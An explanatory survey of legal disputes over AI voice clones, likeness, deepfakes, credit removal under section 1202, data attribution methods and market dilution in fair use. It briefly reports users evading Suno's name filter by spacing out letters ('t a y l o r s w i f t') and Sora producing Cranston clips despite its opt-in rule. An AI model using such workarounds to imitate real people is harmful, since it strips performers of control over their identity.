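Lehrman and Sage both got work from anonymous customers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers. In 2019, Sage earned $400 for recording what her customer called test scripts for radio advertisements. The next year, Lehrman earned $1,200 for recordings "for research purposes only", and he asked for a guarantee that the customer wouldn't use them for anything else. The customers were a Lovo employee and, according to the actors, one of its founders. In 2023, the two actors heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes whose narrator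 sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

The actors sued on nearly every available ground. Judge Paul Oetken sorted their claims in July 2025:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the clones' speech | Dismissed | New sounds that imitate a recording don't infringe it |
| Copyright in the training | Dismissed, with permission to rewrite | The complaint never explained what training is |
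| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Allowed | Lovo had played part of it to investors and online |
| Trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The actors sell their voices as a service, and don't use them as a brand |
| New York's publicity statute | Allowed | A clone is a use of somebody's "voice" |
| New York consumer protection | Allowed | Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights |
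| Breach of contract | Allowed | Messages on Fiverr can make a written contract |
| Fraud and similar claims | Dismissed | They repeated the contract claim or overlapped with the publicity statute |

Oetken rejected the trademark claim because allowing it would have exposed other actors to lawsuits. Trademark infringement doesn't require intent to copy, he reasoned, so Lehrman could have sued a newcomer whose natural voice happened to resemble his. He added that the actors' lack of fame wasn't the problem, since even Babe Ruth's daughters had lost a similar claim over photographs of their father in a calendar.

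Lovo argued that New York's older publicity statute must not cover digital replicas of living people, because the state passed a separate rule on replicas of dead performers in 2021. Oetken answered that lawmakers had no need to add the living, because the state's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated figure can count as a portrait. That case was Lindsay Lohan's suit over a video game character, which she lost because the character wasn't recognisably her. Giving the clones invented names did not defeat the claim against Lovo either. The statute allows only a year to sue, but each new clip the software generates may restart that period.

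The consumer claim is based on Lovo's promise to its subscribers, who thought they were buying a voice they could use in any advertisement. If the publicity statute covers clones, those subscribers could be sued as well, so they got less than they paid for. The actors may complain about this because the promise helped Lovo take their customers.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lehrman v. Lovo*, and Lovo again asked for a dismissal before going bankrupt. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case in May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing, and that Lovo put its assets at $245,224. We won't learn soon whether the actors can prove any of their claims, and even a complete victory might now pay a whole class of voice actors very little.

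### The German voice of Bruce Willis

A Berlin court went further and awarded money to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis (IPKat, *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay'*, 2025). A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos mocking the government. The videos ended by directing viewers to his online shop, which sold "woke zero" T-shirts.

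Germany has no statute on voices, but its judges treat a person's voice as part of a general right of personality. On 20 August, LG Berlin II (2025) held that an AI imitation should be treated like one by a human impersonator, relying on a 1989 Hamburg ruling about an imitation of a dead comedian. It was enough that a fair number of viewers would think Lehmann had taken part, and some had named him in the comments.

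The YouTuber offered three defences:

- He had paid for the voice. The judges thought this irrelevant, because Lehmann had never given the software company permission to make or sell it.
- Listeners would think of Willis, not Lehmann. The judges found that far-fetched, since Germans know that his films are dubbed.
- The videos were satire. The judges accepted that they had satirical content, but it was aimed at the government, and the voice was there to attract viewers to the shop. He remained free to mock ministers in his own voice.

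He had to pay €4,000, the fee reasonable people would have agreed on for two videos, plus legal costs. A casting agent had testified that Lehmann was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and that such work started at about €1,800. A less successful actor would presumably get less, perhaps not enough to justify a lawsuit.

Lehmann won against a customer, whereas Lehrman and Sage sued the company that made the clones. Customers are usually easier to find because they publish the result, but the maker can supply the same voice to thousands of others.

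### Jason Isbell's class action against Suno

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno on 31 August 2026 without making a copyright claim. They say that the company encoded musicians' identities in its model so that a user can "conjure up" a musician by typing a name (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). FindLaw notes that they don't claim to own a genre or allege that Suno reproduced a particular recording. Isbell can therefore bring the suit regardless of who owns his records, and a ruling that training is fair use wouldn't defeat it.

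In early November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared using a musician's name in a prompt to a producer asking a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", which they said the First Amendment would protect. They also say the generator never receives the name because the software replaces it with descriptive tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians answer that users can get round this by typing "t a y l o r s w i f t".

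Suno also argues pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress left musical style unprotected, and the company says these claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". That argument has some force if Suno only supplies accordion music to people who like a certain accordionist. It has much less if the generated singer sounds like Isbell, because copyright never covered his voice. Oetken rejected the same defence, which Lovo raised briefly, because New York's statute protects a person's identity.

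On 24 November the musicians filed a new complaint with 16 more plaintiffs, including the Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig and the estate of the soul singer Sam Moore. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, explains that Suno had objected to four people suing under the laws of states where none of them lived. The musicians are now suing under the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and under Illinois's biometric act. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion on 25 November, but only because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno had asked her to dismiss. She hasn't yet decided whether the claims are sound.

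The new complaint also covers version 6 of Suno's model, released in September, which Suno says it built from scratch on music licensed from Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, points out that the plaintiffs are therefore challenging the product Suno sells today. They say that version 6 still makes accordion-led folk-punk for "Franz Nicolay" and trombone salsa for "Willie Colón", and that it put Colón's name, with the accent, into the lyrics. If the software had replaced the name with tags, the name shouldn't appear in the lyrics, so it must have reached some part of the system, though perhaps only the part that writes the words.

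A label's license to use a recording doesn't necessarily give an AI company the right to use the performer's name and voice. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that the plaintiffs cite Suno's own deal with Warner in their complaint to make this point. That deal promises artists full control over the use of their names and voices, but only if they take part.

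The biometric claim may be harder to prove, because the plaintiffs will have to show that a music generator, which learns from millions of recordings at once, stores something that identifies an individual singer. Cloning software, by contrast, calculates a list of numbers for a speaker that closely resembles a voiceprint. Journalists and podcasters also made biometric claims when they sued NVIDIA in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) mentions similar suits by independent musicians against Google, Suno and Udio's owner.

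Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights are suing Suno in California, and that their complaints cover voice, image and likeness.

### Actors in generated video

OpenAI's Sora 2 app required living people to opt in before anyone could use their faces, yet clips of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared within days of the launch. He took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI, the union and the main talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and regretted the "unintentional generations".

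The dead had no such protection, because OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. After users made insulting clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and his estate complained, OpenAI blocked his likeness and said that representatives of recently deceased people could ask for the same. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him.

An estate's rights over a dead person's voice and likeness vary widely between US states. A person's right to sue for defamation or invasion of privacy generally ends at death. The right of publicity lasts 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York, while some states don't recognise it after death. The estate of the comedian George Carlin sued in California in 2024 over an hour-long podcast special that imitated his voice, and the makers agreed to take it down.

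ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 caused a similar dispute in February 2026, when a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop spread around the world. SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. The studios could object to the use of their characters, but the Cruise clip contained no film characters, only the two actors' faces, which belong to the actors. Around the same time, ByteDance suspended a feature that had reproduced a Chinese video maker's voice from only a photograph of his face. The model had presumably learned to match his voice to his face from his many online videos.

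### Sexual images made without consent

Most victims of sexual deepfakes aren't performers, and their likenesses have no commercial value to protect. Many "nudify" tools need only an ordinary photograph. A woman can send a copyright notice if she took the photograph herself, but not if a friend took it, because the friend owns the copyright. Even if she can send notices, a single picture may have spread to hundreds of sites.

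Lawmakers have acted faster here than on any other kind of replica. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether they are real or generated. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A British act of 2025 makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult, even if the creator never shares it. Minnesota has gone after the tools, with a new law against nudify apps that Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026) mentions. (The law firm represents plaintiffs in a suit against xAI.)

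That suit will test whether victims can hold the developer responsible. Three Tennessee teenagers brought it over images made with the company's Grok models. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse* reports that two more plaintiffs have joined, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and that the suit now also names Stability AI. Because people run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, Stability AI can't filter what they make or withdraw the copies of the model they already have.

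### Writers' names

Text doesn't reproduce a writer's face or voice, but an imitator can use the writer's name. In 2023 the writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon, apparently machine-written, that listed her as the author. Amazon at first asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, which she hadn't. It removed the books after she complained publicly.

The clearest dispute over a text tool concerns Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. Its Expert Review feature offered AI-generated advice in the names of real writers, journalists and scholars, some of them dead, without their consent. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action under publicity law against Superhuman, Grammarly's owner. The company apologised and withdrew the feature.

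The case against Grammarly is easier for the plaintiffs than Isbell's, because Grammarly itself displayed the experts' names in a paid product, whereas the user of a music generator types the musician's name. A chatbot could probably fulfill a request for a story "in the style of" Angwin legally if it didn't put her name on the result, because neither publicity law nor copyright protects a prose style.

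### Three responses to digital replicas

Tennessee, home of the country music industry, acted first. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and faces. The act covers simulated voices and makes companies liable for supplying tools whose main purpose is to imitate particular people without permission. Record labels can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract.

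The NO FAKES bill would give people a national right over their replicas. They could license their replicas for up to ten years at a time, and platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica when notified. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year. In August 2026, Isbell and his co-plaintiffs still had to base their case on a combination of state laws.

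In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing its copyright act to require consent before anybody publishes a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice. News reports that Danes would own the copyright in their faces were misleading, because the proposal would not make a face a work under copyright law.

| | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
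| Who is protected | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, with extra rules for performers |
| Human soundalikes | Possibly, as "voice" includes a simulation | No, only computer-generated replicas | No, only digital imitations |
| After death | 10 years, longer if the estate keeps using the right | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |
| Liability for makers of tools | Yes, if imitation is the main purpose | Yes, if imitation is the main purpose | Not a specific rule |
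| Main exceptions | News, criticism, satire, parody | News, documentary, criticism, satire, parody | Satire, parody, social criticism |
| Status | Law since July 2024 | Bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Proposed in June 2025, with a start planned for March 2026 |

The rule on tools applies only to those whose main purpose is imitating particular people. An app that sells only celebrity voices would be covered. Suno and ElevenLabs can argue that they aren't, because Suno makes all kinds of music and ElevenLabs reads all kinds of scripts.

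Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have opposed NO FAKES on free-speech grounds. People have long impersonated politicians, and films portray real people without their consent. In 2018 a California appeal court threw out a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama in which another actress played her. If she had won, living people could have blocked unflattering dramas about themselves.

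The exceptions in the table are meant to address this, and New York's statute has a similar limit for newsworthy uses. They work reasonably well in court, where a judge has time to ask what a clip is for. The Berlin judges asked whom the satire was aimed at and what the borrowed voice added. A label or an obvious joke may also matter, because a realistic fake can mislead people about what somebody said. In February 2024 the same court granted the German government an injunction against an AI video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz seemed to discuss banning the far-right AfD party (Engleitner, 2024, *Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video*).

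The exceptions work less well on a platform that receives thousands of notices a day. Under NO FAKES, a company would risk damages for leaving up an unlawful replica, but only a user's annoyance for taking down a lawful parody. The bill would penalise people who knowingly send false notices, but not a politician who sincerely believes a parody is unlawful. Its sponsors could reduce the problem by letting users have their clips restored unless the complainant goes to court, as American copyright law already does.

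## Attribution: credit for a work, and tracing an output to its sources

Many creators want credit as well as money. In arguments about generators, the word "attribution" has four meanings:

- Naming the author of a work. Most countries give authors a legal right to this under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The United States gives it only to visual artists, and only for originals and signed editions of up to 200 copies.
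- Keeping the name attached when somebody copies the work. Section 1202 of the US copyright statute deals with this.
- Finding the training works that influenced an output, which researchers call data attribution.
- Labelling an output as generated, or recording which program made it.

A company can do one of these without doing the others. For example, it can label a video "AI-generated" without telling viewers anything about the film-makers whose work trained the model.

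### How each medium loses its credits

A photographer's name usually appears beside a picture or in the file's metadata. LAION used only the alt-text as a caption, so its captions left out credit lines printed under photographs. A visible watermark enters the training data, but the model learns it as part of the scene. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) notes that Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's trade marks on generated pictures.

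Films list their makers at the end, and YouTube creators often put credits in the description under the video. AI developers usually cut training videos into clips of a few seconds, so a clip from the middle doesn't include the credits.

Recorded music has the best identifiers. Each commercial recording normally has a 12-character code called an ISRC, and the song itself has a separate code, the ISWC. Both are stored in databases or file tags, so audio saved from YouTube with YT-DLP normally lacks them. But software such as Content ID can still recognise a recording by its sound, which makes a lost credit easier to restore in music than in other media. Speech datasets, by contrast, often number their speakers instead of naming them.

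An article can lose its author's name and copyright notice when a developer turns the web page into plain text. To do this for its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI used two free programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that keep an article's body and discard the menus, advertisements and footers.

### Section 1202: removing the credit

Section 1202 dates from 1998, like the rule on digital locks. It prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information and knowingly distributing works from which it has been removed. Contreras notes that this information includes not only the author's name and the copyright notice but also a work's title and terms of use. In *Beyond Infringement*, a student article in the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) explains that the original aim was to make internet users aware of those terms.

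The plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing the information would cause, help or hide an infringement.

News sites favor this claim because courts generally don't require them to register their articles first. Raw Story, a US political news site, publishes 40 to 60 articles a day, and registering them all would take a lot of work. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 2,000 articles would come to at least $5 million.

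### Why some news cases failed and others went on

To sue in US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury or a substantial risk of one. Raw Story and its sister site AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024 for removing credits from thousands of articles before training on them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit that November. According to Tobitt, she found no concrete injury, and no substantial risk that ChatGPT would plagiarise one of their articles.

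Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court, disagreed in a similar suit by the news site The Intercept. He thought the harm resembled the damage to property that copyright has always covered (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). He let the removal claim against OpenAI continue, but dismissed a claim about distribution and the claims against Microsoft.

In April 2025 Judge Stein also found standing in the combined cases. His ruling (Southern District of New York, 2025) allowed removal claims against OpenAI by the Daily News newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, but not by *The New York Times*. This was most likely because the successful plaintiffs had described the extraction programs, while the *Times* had described training in more general terms. In December 2025 he allowed a removal claim by Ziff Davis too.

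The Second Circuit, the appeal court for New York, revived Raw Story's suit on 4 December 2026, as Patton (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. Raw Story (2026), in its own account, says the judges focused on text extraction. A program copies the article when it strips the byline, and courts have long recognised unauthorised copying as an injury. The publishers may now amend their complaint.

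A US appeals court voted two to one to revive Raw Story's copyright case against OpenAI (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in dissent that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the credits had been kept. He has a point, because a program that kept every byline when extracting text would copy just as much. The majority left open whether losing the credit is itself an injury.

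Even with standing, the publishers could still lose. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria ruled for the company on section 1202 two days after his fair use decision. He reasoned in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that fair use is not infringement, so removing credits for a fair use can't help an infringement. He thought it made no sense for Congress to excuse the copying but punish the copier for removing "some boilerplate". A New Jersey judge had held the opposite in 2015. If the New York judges find that OpenAI's training was fair use and follow Chhabria, the news sites' claims will also fail.

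### Does the output have to be an exact copy?

The news cases concern credits lost before training, whereas a group of anonymous programmers complained mainly about the output of Copilot, a coding assistant. GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, sells Copilot, which was trained on public code from the site. Many open-source licences let anyone reuse code as long as they keep the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes repeated their code without either.

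In 2024 the trial judge held that section 1202 applies only to identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). Other trial judges had disagreed about whether copies must be identical, and the law firm Venable (2024) describes how the question went to the appeal court for California.

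That court ruled on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), accepting that the programmers had standing but rejecting their claim. Miller held that Copilot doesn't remove credits from an existing work, because it creates new works that never had them. The complaint had included "essentially verbatim" examples, so under this reasoning even a very close copy in the output is apparently not enough unless someone removed the credit from a copy that carried it.

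The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the result. EFF (2025) had defended the distinction between removing a credit from an existing work and omitting it from a new one, and *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow rule. STM, a trade body for academic publishers, had argued on the other side that "identical" isn't in the statute's plain meaning and that text is particularly easy to alter. If a developer could escape liability by changing a comma, the rule would protect writers very little. Without some limit, though, anyone who wrote something similar to an existing work without crediting its author might face a claim.

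The judges refused to consider whether GitHub had removed credits while preparing the training data, because the programmers had given up that argument earlier. The two appeal rulings therefore don't conflict. The programmers still have claims for breach of the open-source licences.

| Case | Works | Where the credit went missing | Result on section 1202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | News | Training copies | Revived in December 2026 |
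| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | News | Training copies | Removal claim allowed |
| Daily News and Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI | News | Training copies | Removal claims allowed |
| *The New York Times v. OpenAI* | News | Training copies | Removal claim dismissed |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Training copies | Meta won, because of fair use |
| *Doe v. GitHub* | Code | Outputs | Dismissal upheld in September 2026 |

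The GitHub ruling binds trial judges in California, where many AI companies are based. Anthropic cited it a day later against the music publishers' section 1202 claim over lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Visual artists have also had little success. Levi and Broitman (2024) note in *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* that the artists suing Stability AI chose to preserve their section 1202 claims. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim over training data but let the artist try again.

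### How data attribution works

Data attribution asks how an output would have changed if a particular work had not been in the training data. Retraining a large model without each work in turn would cost too much, so researchers usually estimate the answer like this:

1. They calculate the work's gradient, a list with one number for each weight. It gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would make the model predict the work better.
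2. They calculate a gradient for the output in the same way.
3. They multiply the two lists, weight by weight, and add up the products. A high total suggests that learning the work pushed the model towards the output, and a negative total suggests that it pushed the model away.
4. They repeat this for every training work and rank the scores.
5. To check the ranking, they retrain once without the top-scoring works and once without the same number chosen at random. If the scores are right, the output should become less likely in the first model than in the second.

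Researchers can instead use unlearning, in which they train the model to forget an output and then look for the training works on which its predictions have worsened most.

### Splitting $100 by influence

Suppose a model has only two weights and three training songs, A, B and C, and $100 is due to their owners for one generated song. The generated song's gradient is (3, 4). The training songs' gradients are (4, 3) for A, (12, 0) for B and (0, 5) for C. Multiplying each training song's gradient by the generated song's, weight by weight, and adding the products gives A a score of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, B a score of 36 and C a score of 20. The money is split in proportion to the scores, so the owner of B gets 36/80 of it, or $45.

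B's score is high partly because its gradient is long. Some methods remove this effect by comparing only the directions of the two lists, using the cosine of the angle between them. The scores become 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8.

Another approach is to subtract each song's average score across everything the model generates. If those averages are 17, 33 and 10, the remaining scores are 7, 3 and 10.

| Method | A | B | C |
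|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gradients | $30 | $45 | $25 |
| Compare directions only | $41 | $25 | $34 |
| Multiply, then subtract the song's average | $35 | $15 | $50 |

Each song ranks first under one method. B's owner could argue that B helped with every song the model makes and deserves a share of the payment for each. C's owner could answer that the customer paid for this particular song. The scores can't settle that argument. Whoever designs the payment also has to decide how to treat negative scores, since few songwriters would agree to pay when their song scores below zero.

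### How far the methods have got

Music researchers have done the most work on payment, and some have proposed splitting royalties by influence scores. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, tested how well such scores would work for this. They further trained four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks and generated 480 pieces with each. They scored every segment against every piece using six attribution methods and three variants of one of them.

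Part of each training track's attribution score was the same whatever the model generated. In one model, this common part accounted for 65% of the variation in scores under one method and about 2% under another, compared with 0.2% by chance. A royalty scheme that used the first method would keep paying the owners of the same tracks for almost every generated song. Han and colleagues compare the common part to a general payment for training, and suggest separating it from a track's influence on a group of outputs or on a single output.

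The study also checked the scores by removing 3,000 segments, a tenth of the data, and retraining. Removing high-scoring segments always harmed the model more than removing random ones, so the scores do reflect some influence on the model. But without the segments that scored highest overall, the probability of each audio token fell by only about 0.1% to 2% more than after a random removal. The study covered only the extra training, not the other music the models had learned from before it.

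The list of most influential segments also changed with how the researchers grouped similar pieces. To isolate influence on a single piece, they subtracted the influence shared by its group, defined either by genre or by pattern of scores. Switching between these groupings replaced about half of the top 50 segments under three methods and 20% to 36% under the others. Pieces with similar score patterns belonged to the same genre only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

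Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, built a test for methods that search for similar music. They chose 50 melodies, 25 instruments, 50 musicians and 8 genres as targets, and trained 648 versions of three music generators, each on one to six clips of a single target, so the right clips were known. They generated 95,456 samples and checked whether similarity software could find those clips. The results varied widely and were often poor. *ARIA* (2026) found that some methods returned nearly the same tracks for every generated piece.

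A third option for music is to keep records. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes systems in which users pick reference songs and the software logs them. The log is reliable for those songs, but it leaves out everything the model learned in training.

In 2024, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues tested unlearning as a way to trace generated images to their sources, using a small generator trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. They made it forget a generated picture, removed the 500 training photographs that it had become worst at predicting, about 0.4% of the total, and retrained it from scratch. The new model's version of the picture differed more from the original than it did when photographs were removed at random. The test is convincing for a small model, but the method is slow because it has to check every training picture for each output. A faster method from the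 same group, published in 2025, learns to imitate the slower method's ranking of training pictures and can search a collection the size of Stable Diffusion's in seconds.

For text, the best-known tool is OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025. It finds stretches of a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows up to ten source documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. It works for the institute's OLMo models because the institute publishes their training data, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs. It can't trace a paraphrase, and its designers warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

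Attribution research on video is newer. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), Xindi Wu and colleagues estimate which training clips a model learned motion from, giving less weight to static backgrounds. They tested the method by using it to pick training clips, and viewers preferred the resulting model to the original 74% of the time. The method can help developers choose clips, but this result is only indirect evidence about who deserves payment.

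For speech, researchers have mostly tried to identify the program that made a fake clip. Tracing a clip to its source recordings matters less when a voice is cloned, because the cloner has usually chosen one person's recordings. Lehrman and Sage relied on their Fiverr messages rather than an influence score.

| Medium | Main approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Unlearning and gradients | Retraining checks cover only small models |
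| Music | Gradients; similarity search; logs of reference songs | Methods disagree about who influenced what |
| Text | Exact matching | Needs the training data and misses paraphrases |
| Video | Gradients weighted towards movement | Tested for choosing data, not for credit |
| Speech | Identifying the cloning program | Doesn't identify the speakers behind a general model |

### Why similarity doesn't show influence

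Similarity search takes little compute and works without access to the model. But it is an unreliable way to decide whom to pay, because the recordings that sound most like an output may not be the ones that influenced it. A generated blues song may resemble a record that the developer never had. The model may also have learned how a voice sits above a guitar from thousands of unrelated recordings, none of which sound much like the song.

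Han and colleagues cite an earlier study of music in which a training work's similarity to the output matched its influence poorly on average, but well for the most influential works. Some similar works even made the output less likely. Results also depend on the software, since one program may respond mainly to instruments and another to melody.

Similarity is still good evidence of copying when the match is long and detailed, as with the lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, but it is a poor basis for dividing money among works that the output doesn't copy.

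### Works issued under somebody else's name

Some creators get credit for things they didn't make. Fake books on Amazon under Jane Friedman's name were an early case. In 2025 a fan told the English folk singer Emily Portman about a new album under her name that she hadn't recorded. That summer a new song appeared on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989.

Music is especially exposed to false credits because streaming services rely on distributors to name the artist. An impostor who enters a known singer's name can get music onto that singer's page and reach her listeners. AI-generated text can also credit authors with works that don't exist. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list, partly written with AI, in which ten of the 15 books didn't exist, including a novel credited to Isabel Allende.

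Section 1202 also prohibits false copyright information, but only if the person supplying it intends to cause or hide an infringement. A wholly new song under Portman's name may not infringe anyone's copyright. British law would help her more, because it gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them, lasting until 20 years after death. Americans have to rely mainly on publicity and trademark law. In either country, she would first have to find out who uploaded the song.

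### What labels and watermarks can prove

C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to a file, listing details such as the camera or AI program that made it and any later edits. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, that the signer owns the work, or that the owners of the training data agreed to its use. A missing record proves nothing, because screenshots discard it and many platforms strip it. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID are hidden in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so they survive more copying than a C2PA record does. A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model made the output. Its absence doesn't show that a person made it, since other models may not use the watermark and editing can erase it. Text watermarks are weakest in short or reworded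 passages. Neither C2PA records nor watermarks identify the works that influenced an output. A photographer can use C2PA to sign her own pictures, and anyone who strips out her name to hide an infringement may be violating section 1202 of US copyright law.

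## Whether generated works replace the originals in the market

US judges often give the effect on the market more weight than any other fair use factor, so many of the pending suits over training may turn on whether generators cost the owners money. Owners describe three kinds of loss. For a novelist who writes thrillers set on ferries, they would look like this:

- Direct substitution: a chatbot recites her book, or enough of it, and someone who would have bought a copy doesn't.
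- Lost licence fees: the developer would have paid to train on her book if the law had required it.
- Market dilution: the chatbot copies nothing, but customers use it to write thousands of ferry thrillers, which take some of her readers and make her books harder to find.

Nobody disputes that direct substitution counts as harm, but few copyright owners can prove it, because models memorise few works and the big developers filter their chatbots' output.

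The claim for lost licence fees is partly circular. A developer owes a fee only if the copying needs permission, which is what the judge is trying to decide. If every lost fee counted, no use could be fair, since the owner could always have charged for it. In 1994 the appeal court in New York therefore counted only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied journal articles, partly because a clearing house already sold licences for photocopying. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for AI training. The US Copyright Office would count them wherever owners already sell training licences or probably will.

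### The dilution argument

Dilution is the only kind of loss that an illustrator can plead when a generator imitates her style without copying any of her pictures. The argument has three premises:

1. Generated works serve the same buyers as the originals.
2. The generator could not make them without having copied the originals.
3. The law counts such competition as harm to the originals.

If all three hold, the market factor favours the owner.

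Developers can argue that most outputs replace nothing. Few people would have paid a poet for a colleague's birthday rhyme, and fans of a particular novelist want that novelist's next book rather than a generated one. Substitution is more convincing where buyers care about function, as with a photograph of a handshake for a brochure, background music for a café, or a guide to growing tomatoes.

Adobe says it trained its Firefly image generator on its own stock library and on openly licensed or out-of-copyright pictures, and Suno says it built version 6 on licensed music. If such generators compete with the originals as well as unlicensed ones do, the unlicensed copying caused little of the harm. How much worse a licensed generator would be is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between media and from year to year. Developers also argue that no single novel makes a noticeable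 difference to a model. That argument is weak, because in 1994 the Supreme Court told judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

Critics of the dilution theory argue that copyright gives owners control over copies of their work but not over their rivals. Judge Alsup rejected the theory in the Anthropic case, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write. Developers can also cite a 1992 ruling by the federal appeal court that covers California. It let the games maker Accolade copy Sega's programs to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console, even though those games competed with Sega's.

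Copyright owners reply that the statute tells judges to consider the effect of "the use" on the market for a work or on its value. They argue that the use here is the copying, and that if it leads to many competing works, that is one of its effects. They can also distinguish the Sega case, because Accolade wanted the functional parts of the programs, which copyright doesn't protect, and its own staff wrote the games, whereas a text generator learns from the sentences themselves.

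### Kadrey v. Meta and the Copyright Office

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge Chhabria thought market dilution was the argument most likely to win, although the authors had barely raised it.

He used biographies as an example. A model trained on them could produce any number of new ones. Robert Caro's books on Lyndon Johnson would probably keep their readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some, and fewer people would then write them. He thought ordinary romances and spy novels faced the same risk. He answered the objection that no generated book copies the plaintiffs' books by saying that "indirect substitution is still substitution".

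Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to prove it. Its expert's analysis showed that the release of Llama had not reduced the plaintiffs' sales. The plaintiffs offered no figures, and Meta won. The decision binds only those 13 people, because Chhabria ruled before deciding whether they could represent other authors. A later plaintiff who wants to use Chhabria's reasoning will need sales data by genre and a way to separate the effect of AI from other influences on book sales.

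The Copyright Office had reached much the same view a month earlier, in the part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that deals with training. It admitted that the question was "uncharted territory" but read the word "effect" in the statute broadly. It worried that the speed and scale of generation could reduce sales of originals and make them harder to find. It also counted imitations of style as a market effect, so an artist who can't sue over an imitation could still cite it as a reason the training wasn't fair use.

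Judges don't have to follow the US Copyright Office's report. The Office released it on 9 May 2025 as a pre-publication version, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

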